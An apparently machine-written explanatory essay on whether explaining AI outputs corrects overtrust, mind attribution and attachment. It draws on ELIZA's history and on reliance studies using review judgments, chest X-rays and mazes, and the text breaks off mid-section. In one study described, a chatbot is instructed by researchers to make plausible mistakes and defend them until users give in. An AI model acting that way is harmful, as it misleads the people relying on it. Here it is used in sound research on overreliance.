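# Whether explanations of AI outputs correct overtrust and the attribution of human qualities

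## The idea that explaining an AI corrects misplaced trust in it

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) systems often misjudge them. They accept wrong answers because they read well, they credit the software with feelings and intentions, and some grow attached to it. A common remedy is to tell users why the system gave a certain answer, how it works, or simply that it is a machine, in the expectation that they will then see it more accurately. Much of the research on "explainable AI" is based on some version of this idea, as are the small notices under chat windows.

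The idea that explaining an AI corrects misplaced trust in it dates back to the first chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) described a program that could hold a typed conversation in English. Weizenbaum began by predicting that once a program is explained "in language sufficiently plain to induce understanding, its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and starts to see the program as a curiosity rather than as intelligent. Weizenbaum wanted his explanation to change how readers saw ELIZA in this way, and he wrote that few programs ever needed it more.

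He based the prediction on an idea he had borrowed from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in a 1962 article, which the historical study *The Limits of Computation* discusses. The idea was that a process looks intelligent to an observer who cannot follow how it gets its results. If so, explaining the process should stop it from looking intelligent.

### How ELIZA turned a sentence into a reply

ELIZA's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats the patient's own words as questions. In the paper's sample conversation, the user says early on that her boyfriend made her come here. She goes on to talk about her mother and her father, who she says is afraid of everybody. When the program asks what else comes to mind about her father, she types "Bullies." The program then asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here.

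It is a good question. A frightened father, bullies, a boyfriend who makes her do things: somebody seems to have been listening.

When the user typed "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", the program discarded "Well" because it had found no keyword before the comma. It then found the keyword "my", swapped "my" for "your" and "me" for "you", and printed the phrase back to her. Whenever "my" was the most important keyword in a sentence, the program also joined the rest of the phrase to a stock opening, picked at random from four, and put the result in a queue. No rule connected "bullies" with boyfriends. The program printed the first item in the queue because "bullies" matched no keyword and an internal counter was in the right state.

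Most replies took even simpler rules. One template matches "you", then any words, then "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", its rule drops the opening, keeps the words in the middle, and produces "What makes you think I hate you". It would work the same way with a made-up verb, turning "It seems that you blorf me" into "What makes you think I blorf you". The largest script at the time had about 50 keywords. A year later, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) told readers that any continuity they had noticed in the conversation, except in the last reply, was "entirely illusionary".

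Anyone who has followed these steps has probably felt some of the crumbling. But conditions were ideal, because the explanation was short and complete, the program was tiny, and the reader had no history with it.

### The stubborn subjects and the secretary

The 1966 paper also reports that some subjects were "very hard to convince that ELIZA (with its present script) is not human", which seems to conflict with its opening claim that a program's magic crumbles once its workings are explained. Weizenbaum did not say how many subjects there were or how anyone tried to convince them. They may have been told only that ELIZA was a machine, with no explanation of its keywords and templates, in which case they do not refute the claim. The paper proposes experiments on what subjects come to believe about the machine after being told that one is answering, but it reports no results from any. *ELIZA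 Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA for such studies of how people interpret what they read, and never meant it as a chatbot.

People who doubt that explanation works usually cite a different story, about Weizenbaum's secretary. In his 1967 version, she had watched him work on the program for a long time and one day asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote, but after a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. In his 1976 retelling, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, she had watched for "many months and therefore surely knew it to be merely a computer program" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024). From his experience with ELIZA, he concluded in the book that short exposures to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

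This story does not easily support that conclusion, because it does not clearly show that she was deluded. In a recording that the radio programme 99% Invisible broadcast, Weizenbaum says that he was looking over her shoulder to check that everything worked. Someone typing about her private life has good reason to want her employer out of the room, whatever she believes about the machine. The session was also printed on paper, and a commentator whom *The Limits of Computation* quotes suggests that users may have experienced the printed record rather like a diary, which would not require any false belief about the machine.

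The details also differ between accounts. In 1967 she asks to try the program, but in the recording he asks her in and sits her down. Berry and Ciston at first wondered whether she was a composite or a running joke at MIT, though they wrote in an update to their article that they now believe they know her name. They also warn that later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" of the sample conversation. The evidence is therefore one witness's account of one person, with no record of what she typed. If the story is true, it shows that knowing ELIZA was a program did not stop someone from confiding in it, but it does not show whether she thought the program understood her.

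According to a history in IEEE Spectrum, users' sense of intimacy persisted even after Weizenbaum explained how the machine worked. The most relevant test would be whether that feeling survives an explanation, but neither his 1966 paper nor his 1967 paper reports such a test, so the claim is weak evidence.

### Three different errors

The secretary's story could illustrate several mistakes, or none. The 1976 passage describes two reactions separately. People became "emotionally involved" with the computer, and they "anthropomorphized it". Later writers used one phrase, the "ELIZA effect", for much of this. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described the effect as reading "far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols". When asking whether explanation works, it is better to consider these reactions separately.

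*Overtrust* means believing an AI system to be more capable or more reliable than it is. Someone who asks a chatbot for the safe dose of a medicine and accepts the answer without checking may be overtrusting it, and testing the chatbot on doses that pharmacists already know would help show whether they are. Weizenbaum pointed to this danger in 1966. People responsible for decisions must constantly judge how far to believe a computer's output, and ELIZA had shown how easily a program can appear to understand, and hence perhaps to have judgment.

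*Mind attribution* means crediting a system with mental capacities such as intentions, feelings or consciousness. In May 2026, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins published two essays about his long conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Gleick recounts in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* that Dawkins asked what it was like to be Claude, and the chatbot replied that it was unsure whether it had any inner life to report. After showing it a novel he was writing, Dawkins told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" He knows that Claude is software and follows the philosophical literature on consciousness, so if he was mistaken, a notice saying "this is a machine" would not have corrected him.

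The qualification "if anything did" is meant seriously. Anyone can read ELIZA's whole script and find nothing in it that could plausibly be a feeling, but philosophers disagree about what would even count as evidence of feeling in today's systems. The most we can fairly expect of a correction is that it makes people's beliefs about machine minds depend more on evidence and less on how well the machine talks.

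*Attachment* is an emotional bond to an AI system that shows in closeness, dependence or distress at losing it. Unlike a belief, an emotional bond cannot be true or false. People cry over characters in novels, for example, while knowing that they are fictional. Attachment may need correcting when it rests on a false belief ("it misses me when I'm away") or when it harms the person. In the second case, there may be no false belief for an explanation to remove.

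A person can easily make one of these errors without the others. A driver can follow a navigation app into a field without liking it or thinking that it has a mind. Someone else can be very fond of a companion chatbot but think it is hopelessly unreliable on facts. If an explanation corrects one error, that is therefore only weak evidence that it corrects the others.

### Three things people call an explanation

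"Explanation" can also mean several things. An *output explanation* gives the reason for a particular answer. For example, a bank's app might tell an applicant that its system declined the loan mainly because of two missed payments. A *system explanation* describes how the AI works in general, what it can do and where it fails. For example, a teacher might tell her class that a chatbot composes text from patterns it picked up in training, and can therefore produce the title of a book that doesn't exist. A *disclosure* is a short notice that the user is dealing with an AI, or that the AI has a certain fault, such as the line under a chat box warning that the assistant makes mistakes.

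An output explanation of ELIZA would trace the "Bullies" reply back to the queue. A system explanation would describe how the program uses keywords and templates, and a disclosure would tell the subject that there is no human at the other end. The secretary knew at least what a disclosure would have told her, but nobody recorded whether she ever understood how the rules worked.

Weizenbaum's remark about crumbling magic concerns a system explanation of ELIZA, which was so small that anyone who understood the system could work out its individual replies by hand. Nobody can do this with a modern language model, which computes each piece of text from billions of numerical settings that no programmer wrote. A user may understand how such models work in general and still not know whether a particular answer about a medicine is right.

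### From reading to acting

For any of these explanations to correct anything, the user has to go through several steps, any of which can fail. The user has to read the explanation, understand it, change a belief, and then act or feel differently because of that change.

An explanation fails most simply when the person never reads it, as when a loan applicant doesn't open the panel that lists the reasons for a decision. People can also misunderstand an explanation without noticing. For example, a pupil who hears that an AI's answers come from "patterns it picked up in training" may imagine a store of checked facts.

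People can keep a belief even after they understand the evidence against it, and Weizenbaum offered an account of how. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and he says "Tell me about boats", you assume he has a purpose, not that he knows nothing about boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption about the program and supplied the background knowledge and insight themselves. An odd reply could even raise their opinion of it, because they had to imagine something cleverer to explain it. They would give up this view of the program only when their excuses for it became too large or contradicted each other. This was an observation about conversation that Weizenbaum did not test in an experiment. If it is right, users could excuse a fault described in a warning much as they excuse a bad reply.

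On the most natural reading of her story, the secretary belongs at the final link, because she had an accurate belief that did not change her behaviour. A more ordinary example would be a clerk who knows that the software gets one case in ten wrong but approves everything anyway because checking takes all afternoon.

The losses at each link multiply. If four users in five make it through each of the four links, only about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) reach the end. The figures are invented, but they show how an explanation could succeed with most people at every link and still fail with most people overall. They also suggest some care in reading studies, because a comprehension quiz tests whether people understood and a questionnaire tests what they say they believe, but neither shows what they do when given a wrong answer. Weizenbaum's own prediction covers only belief. His observer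 moves the program to another shelf, but Weizenbaum doesn't say whether the observer goes on using it.

### Trust can also be too low

By 1967 Weizenbaum thought that programs should expose their own misunderstandings, in addition to being explained from outside. DOCTOR had hidden its misunderstandings to keep conversations going. He had since rewritten ELIZA so that it could calculate, and given it a script that showed users what it had not understood. When a user said that the radius of a ball was 10 and asked for its area, the program first asked whether it should treat the ball as a circle. The user said no, so it proposed a sphere, and it printed 1256.6359 only after the user said yes. A user could see the limits of the program's knowledge before it answered, without reading an explanation of keywords.

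That answer was correct to within rounding, but someone who had read the 1966 paper and dismissed ELIZA as a curiosity would have had every reason to ignore it. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that ELIZA's design was more sophisticated than the simple pattern-matching therapist of popular imagination, and that most accounts leave this out.

Any program, good or bad, can be broken into small steps that look unimpressive one at a time, so people can think "I could have written that" about any of them. Explaining a system by showing people these steps will therefore tend to lower their opinion of it, even when it deserves a high one.

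The modern equivalent is "it only predicts the next word". This is roughly how a language model produces text, one small piece at a time, adding each piece to what came before. But the phrase leaves out what determines each piece, so it is a poor guide to what the model can do. Language models now prove mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Someone who concludes from the phrase that a model cannot really do mathematics will reject correct proofs, and may well still believe the model about a court case that never took place.

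Correcting trust therefore has to mean matching it to the AI's reliability, which sometimes requires more trust. If an assistant gets nine answers in ten right, and a warning alarms users so much that they reject all ten, the warning prevents one mistake and causes nine. A study that counted only the wrong answers users accepted would rate this warning as completely effective, because it would leave out the correct answers they rejected.

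## How researchers measure whether trust has been corrected

Researchers cannot judge a correction only by counting the wrong answers that people accept, as the example of the alarming warning showed. The trust questionnaires that many researchers hand out at the end of an experiment can be just as misleading. Better measures exist, and their results sometimes contradict a study's own conclusions.

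### Why asking people about trust is not enough

A typical questionnaire asks participants how far they agree, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." If an explanation lowers the average from 5 to 4, researchers still can't tell whether it corrected participants' trust, because that depends on how reliable the AI is, and no point on the scale corresponds to an error rate. A better question is how many of the AI's next hundred answers will be right, because researchers can compare participants' estimates with the actual number.

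Even so, people don't always act on what they report. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they would rely on an AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425). Their ratings accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and likewise concluded that trust ratings do not reveal whether people rely on an AI appropriately. (Research on mind attribution leans on rating scales for mental capacities, since there is often no action to observe.)

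### Two rates instead of one

Behaviour alone doesn't always show whether a participant relied on the AI. If she correctly decides that a hotel review is fake, as the AI advised, she may have followed the advice or already thought the review was fake.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by having people answer twice, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice. They set aside every case in which the first answer already matched the advice, and calculated two rates from the rest:

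- *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

Someone who always ignores the AI's advice scores 0 percent on relative AI reliance and 100 percent on relative self-reliance, while someone who always follows its advice gets the opposite scores. To score well on both, a person needs some idea of when the AI is wrong.

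Schemmer and colleagues tested the rates with 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw an output explanation that highlighted the words that had counted most towards it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6 percent without the highlighting and 38.9 percent with it. Relative self-reliance was 71.9 percent without it and 69.5 percent with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Average trust ratings were almost the same in both groups (4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it), so a questionnaire would have missed the difference in behaviour.

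People without explanations kept their own answer in 71.9 percent of the cases where they were right and in 70.4 percent of the cases where they were wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the first rate as a sign that these people could recognise wrong advice, but the similarity of the two rates suggests that they were simply stubborn.

The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples took right advice more often than people who saw only which features had mattered. They were also worse at resisting wrong advice than people who got no explanation. It is hard to tell from two percentages whether such a change is an improvement, but some mathematics helps.

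### Separating discrimination from leaning

Signal detection theory describes how an observer distinguishes a signal from noise. Applied to AI advice, it assumes that the user finds each answer more or less plausible and accepts any answer above some threshold. Right answers seem more plausible than wrong ones on average, but the two groups overlap. If plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, the user can be described by two numbers, the distance between the groups' averages and the position of the threshold.

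Let H be the share of right answers that the user accepts, and F the share of wrong answers. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then, in the form that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first number, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination as the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is zero for someone who accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. The second, c, measures the user's general leaning, which is towards accepting answers if c is negative and towards rejecting them if it is positive.

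Suppose a user accepts 84 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones, which gives her a d′ of about 1 and a c of about −0.5. After an alarming warning, she accepts 50 percent of right answers and 16 percent of wrong ones. Her overreliance has dropped by about two thirds, but her d′ is still about 1, so she is no better at telling which answers are wrong. Only her c has changed, to about +0.5, because she now accepts fewer answers of both kinds.

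The same method works for the hotel reviews. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the formulas to cases where the person and the AI disagree, so H is relative AI reliance and F is the rate at which self-reliance fails. The group averages give a d′ of about 0.04 without the highlighted words and 0.23 with them. The highlighting may have helped a little, but without it people could barely tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

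### Testing a claim about reasoning traces

An experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. The researchers gave high school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems each, taken from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too difficult for participants to solve alone, but manageable with an explanation. The language model DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

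There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace, the intermediate text it produces before its final answer, and a third saw a short summary of the trace. The fourth group read an explanation, written afterwards by another model, of why the answer was correct, and the fifth read arguments both for and against it. Palod and colleagues published the two acceptance rates, from which d′ and c follow:

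| What participants saw | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Another table in the paper gives precision (P), the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, which is the same as H. When half the answers are wrong, F = H(1 − P)/P. For the trace, F is 0.76 × 0.421/0.579, or about 55 percent. The two tables differ slightly, but the d′ values barely change: 0.19 for the answer alone, 0.57 for the trace, 0.46 for the one-sided explanation and 0.54 for the arguments on both sides.

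Palod and colleagues concluded that only the two-sided version "genuinely improves users' ability to distinguish correct from incorrect AI outputs". Their numbers don't support the word "only". People who saw the trace had a d′ at least as high, and both groups had the same accuracy in the main results, 60.4 percent. In the statistical model, their odds of a correct judgment were practically identical (odds ratio 1.01, p = .93). The table also shows that people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones with the summary than with the answer alone, although the paper says this happened only with the two-sided version.

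People who read the trace accepted more answers overall, whereas people who read both sides were no more inclined to accept answers than those who saw the bare answer. That could be a good reason to prefer two-sided explanations where accepting a wrong answer would be harmful, but it doesn't show that they make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The sample is also too small to rank the trace against the two-sided version. Each group made at most 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the seven-point gap between them in wrong answers accepted is about seven judgments. If all judgments are treated as independent, each d′ has a margin of error of roughly ±0.36. Even the improvement over the bare answer is uncertain. Accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with the two-sided version, with a 95 percent interval from −2.6 to +17.0. A model that allowed for differences between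 people and problems gave p = .032, but this was one of fifteen such comparisons and would not be significant after a standard correction for that many. All four kinds of added text did better than the bare answer, so perhaps any of them helps somewhat.

Participants' opinions would have produced a different ranking. They said the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer for 83 percent of the one-sided explanations, but only 56.5 percent of the traces. The one-sided explanations were the most popular, but participants also accepted the most wrong answers with this type of explanation.

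### How the AI's error rate shapes the result

Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong because a study needs many wrong answers to measure how well participants tell them from right ones. If the AI were nearly perfect, participants would see few errors, and every explanation would look fine because people who trusted everything would usually be right.

But the AI's error rate also affects which explanation looks best. The trace and the two-sided version tied at 60.4 percent. If the AI got only one answer in ten wrong, and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, readers of the trace would judge about 72 percent of answers correctly and readers of the two-sided version about 66 percent. The trace would do better because its readers accept more answers, and most answers would be right. If nine answers in ten were wrong, the two-sided version would do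 better.

The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and it is even more sensitive to how often the AI makes errors. For the trace it was 41.9 percent. If one answer in ten were wrong and people behaved the same way, it would fall to about 7 percent, so the published figure doesn't measure the risk that an ordinary user runs.

People would probably accept answers more readily from a more reliable AI, and they should. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the best leaning is c = ln[e/(1 − e)]/d′, where e is the AI's error rate and d′ measures how well the user can tell right answers from wrong ones. When half the answers are wrong, the best c is zero. When one in ten is wrong and d′ is 0.54, the best c is about −4, which in practice means accepting everything. A user with that c would overrely whenever the AI was wrong,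 and could do better only by improving her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Mistakes in trusting AI often differ in how much harm they do. Accepting a wrong dose of a medicine, for example, is usually worse than double-checking a right one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore treats overreliance as setting the threshold for accepting an output too low for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as setting it too high. This seems more sensible than calling every accepted error a failure of trust, though researchers then have to decide what the stakes are.

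The hotel-review experiment has the same problem. The AI was 86 percent accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Participants working alone were right about 55 percent of the time, so they had little to gain from following it. Outside the experiment, if the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, the AI would be right in about five out of six disagreements, and people who resisted its advice as much as the participants did would lose far more accuracy by doing so.

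A reliable AI can also make an explanation look more useful than it is. If most advice is right, anything that makes people accept more of it will raise the share of cases they handle correctly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the researchers found no evidence that explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently, and they warned against taking the gain to mean that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

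Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, went further and measured how much each kind of failure worsens people's decisions. They compared people with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's own answer and the AI's in each case. They then calculated how well this ideal decision-maker would do if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the people did. The drop in its performance under that restriction is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The rest of the gap between the people and the unrestricted ideal is the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases.

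Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law school admission test. Participants had relied on the AI more than the ideal would, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss in performance came from poor discrimination between cases where they should have followed the AI and cases where they should not. The ideal is a harsh standard because the main analysis effectively assumes knowledge of how each case turns out, although Guo and colleagues report the same conclusions when the ideal is less well informed. If they are right, telling those participants to trust the AI less would have improved their performance almost not at all.

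### What behaviour logs can add

All these measures are based on the final decision, which is hard to assess when someone spends half an hour with a chatbot and ends up with a travel plan. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, used a browser extension to log the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses of 77 people as they ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. Participants had help from a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to make plausible mistakes and defend them. For the summary and the trip, overreliance was the share of these planted errors that remained in the finished work. For the ranking, it was how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

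The researchers divided the logs into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, used a computer to group similar segments, and checked which groups were associated with high or low overreliance. While planning the trip, people who overrelied typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who overrelied less copied and pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes edited the pasted text, and tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot. In the ranking task, some heavy overreliers switched back to the chatbot for each item, while others read its answer once and then finished the ranking themselves.

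Laziness alone does not easily explain one pattern of overreliance. Nine people in the ranking task paused for a long time, then typed and retyped questions to the chatbot, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" They had noticed that something might be wrong, but they asked the same chatbot that had made the error. One participant who had argued with the chatbot reported that "it convinced me".

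These patterns can suggest overreliance but don't prove it. Every task had a 15-minute limit, so anyone might paste in a hurry, and someone who knows little about Copenhagen may copy a false ticket price without being especially trusting. Liu and colleagues acknowledge such alternative causes and say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. Their scores for the summary and the trip also measure only one half of appropriate reliance, which is rejecting bad advice. A participant who ignored the chatbot and wrote everything herself would get a perfect score because she kept none of the planted errors, even if she also rejected good advice.

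In experiments on explanations, logs could still help researchers find where a correction fails. If a user accepts a wrong answer, researchers cannot tell from the final decision alone whether the user read the explanation and believed it or never scrolled down to it.

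## Explanations of single predictions and the cost of checking them

An explanation can't correct anyone who doesn't check the answer against it, and checking takes effort. Much of the research on this effort uses AI systems far simpler than a chatbot, which sort things into a few categories, for example hotel reviews into genuine and fake. The explanation marks the parts of the input that counted most, such as highlighted words in a text, coloured patches on an X-ray, or factors like mileage for a used car. The hope is that users will reject an answer when they see that the AI relied on something irrelevant.

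LIME, a popular method for finding the important words, deletes words from the text at random, runs the altered versions through the AI, and records how the prediction changes. It doesn't examine the AI's internal workings. If the AI becomes much less certain that a review is positive whenever "delightful" is missing, LIME highlights that word strongly. A related method, SHAP, calculates how much factors such as mileage contributed to a prediction. Neither method tests whether the prediction is right, so the user still has to check it.

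### A book review that the AI misjudged

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people to decide whether book reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer by hovering over one of two buttons, with its confidence written underneath. One review began with praise but ended negatively. Marvin hovered over "positive" with 62.7 percent confidence, but the right answer was "negative".

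Suppose the AI labels a review positive and highlights only the opening sentence, in the colour of the "positive" button. The user checks whether that sentence supports the AI's answer, and it does, because the sentence is positive. The evidence that the answer is wrong is in the unhighlighted text, and to find it she has to read to the end, as she would have done without the AI. Bansal and colleagues point out that people could easily stop at the highlighted sentence and miss the ending.

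The actual display also highlighted the most negative sentence in a second colour, because the AI's confidence was low. This makes the check much quicker, since the user can compare two sentences instead of reading everything. (A researcher had picked both sentences by hand for this version of the experiment, to find out how well highlighting could work at its best.)

Highlighting exposes some errors more directly. If an AI called a review positive because of the word "great" in "a great disappointment", a reader could see the mistake by glancing at the highlighted word.

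### Highlights that made people agree more

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews and answering questions from a US law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Earlier experiments had reported that explanations made people more accurate, but in all eight that Bansal and colleagues compared, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, people with the AI's help 74.6 percent, and the AI alone 87.0 percent, so anything that made those people agree with the AI more often would have looked like a success.

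The new experiment therefore used reviews and questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the law questions. For the reviews, participants could earn a large bonus only if they got more than 90 percent right, so agreeing with the AI every time would not be enough.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent, better than either people or the AI alone. Those who also saw highlighted words reached 88 percent. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

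On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but the averages hid these opposite changes. In signal detection terms, the explanations mainly made people more inclined to accept the AI's answer. This fits the later analysis of the law questions by Guo and colleagues, who attributed most of the lost performance to poor discrimination.

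The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw highlighted words did 5 percent better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone had correctly judged the reviews the AI got wrong, so its mistakes were easy to spot. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and became more wary.

The confidence figure may have done so well because people could already use it to find the AI's likely mistakes. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. It was wrong on 28 percent of the reviews in that half and 4 percent in the other. To help further, highlighted words would have had to add something to a figure that was already quite useful.

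Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the arguments for both answers only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Hand-picked highlights did not significantly improve accuracy either, although people liked them. In the beer task, 70 percent of those who saw them found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence.

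### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

Amateurs judging beer reviews may not care much about the result. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment in the medical journal JAMA with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians diagnosed real cases of acute respiratory failure (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). An AI estimated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which coloured the areas of the chest X-ray that the AI had relied on.

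Each clinician saw nine cases, according to The Hospitalist. Two came without AI to establish a baseline, six with AI predictions, and the last with a clinical consultation. Without AI, clinicians were correct about 73 percent of the time. A reasonably accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them.

The researchers had also deliberately trained some models to be biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. When clinicians saw predictions from biased models, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points, to roughly 62 percent. Showing them heatmaps did not restore their accuracy, even though the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of older patients.

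These heatmaps contained evidence of the fault, unlike the highlighted praise in the book review. But a coloured patch over a bone shows only which area influenced the model, and not what the model detected there. To catch the error, a clinician had to infer that the patch related to bone density, that bone density related to age, and that the model might be treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. Jabbour similarly said that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

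More recent evidence on medical images is not much more encouraging. The 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 percent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with its predictions, and then with heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the predictions and to 88.5 percent with the heatmaps, but the second gain was not statistically significant. In another, 118 people without medical expertise rated two kinds of highlighting below images showing what would have changed the AI's diagnosis. They reported more understanding, trust and satisfaction with these images, but the ratings don't show whether they would have caught more mistakes.

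### Five experiments with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) proposed that such results arise because people weigh, often unconsciously, whether checking is worth the effort, not because they are too lazy or too biased to think about explanations. Someone given an AI's answer can accept it, solve the problem herself, or use the explanation to check it. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. If checking takes as much work as solving the problem, the explanation has not made it easier to be careful, and many people will simply accept the answer.

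On this view, earlier experiments mostly used explanations that saved people little work. Following a written argument about a law school question, for example, takes about as much thought as answering the question.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with 731 people, using many mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, one of them real, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was normally right 80 percent of the time. The usual explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

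| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw a highlighted path | The path reduced overreliance in hard mazes, but not in easy or medium ones |
| 2 | 340, of whom 170 were new | Highlighted path or written directions | Overreliance was lower with the highlighted path in medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | 286, of whom 31 were new | How obvious the explanation made the error, in hard mazes | Overreliance fell to 0 percent with the most obvious version |
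| 4 | 114 | A bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 for each correct hard maze | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | The price of getting an explanation | People gave up more money for explanations that saved more work |

The easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the hard ones 50 by 50. In the hard mazes, the highlighted path also raised overall accuracy, which suggests that people were not just rejecting more of the AI's answers regardless of whether they were correct.

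Study 2 is perhaps the best evidence for the account, because it kept the information in the explanation the same and changed only the work needed to use it. The written directions ("left, left, up, right") described the same kind of path as the highlighting, but people had to trace them through the maze one step at a time. People overrelied on the AI as much with written directions as with no explanation.

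In Study 3, the most obvious explanation turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer, but with so few people the true rate could well be above zero. In a less drastic version, the path stopped at the wall. People who saw this version overrelied less than people with no explanation, but not clearly less than people who saw the ordinary path.

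Study 5 measured how much pay participants would give up for an explanation. They chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits for a maze with an explanation. The offer changed after each choice, approaching the amount at which the participant found the two options equally attractive. Participants gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions. This was worth about two cents at the experiment's exchange rate, which is small but not trivial for a single maze.

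Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the highlighted path to reduce overreliance in the medium mazes too, but it did not. They suggested afterwards that these mazes had not been hard enough. This may be right, but their account had not specified in advance how hard a maze had to be.

The explanations were also unusually good, because a wrong answer always came with a path through a wall, and anyone who followed the path carefully would find the error. Highlighted words in a review don't always reveal an error. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose these "perfect" explanations on purpose and acknowledge that real AI systems don't produce them.

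### When a check is worth the effort

A simplified rule, which does not appear in the paper, makes the cost-benefit account easier to apply. A person should check an answer when

chance of error × chance of catching it × value of catching it > effort of checking

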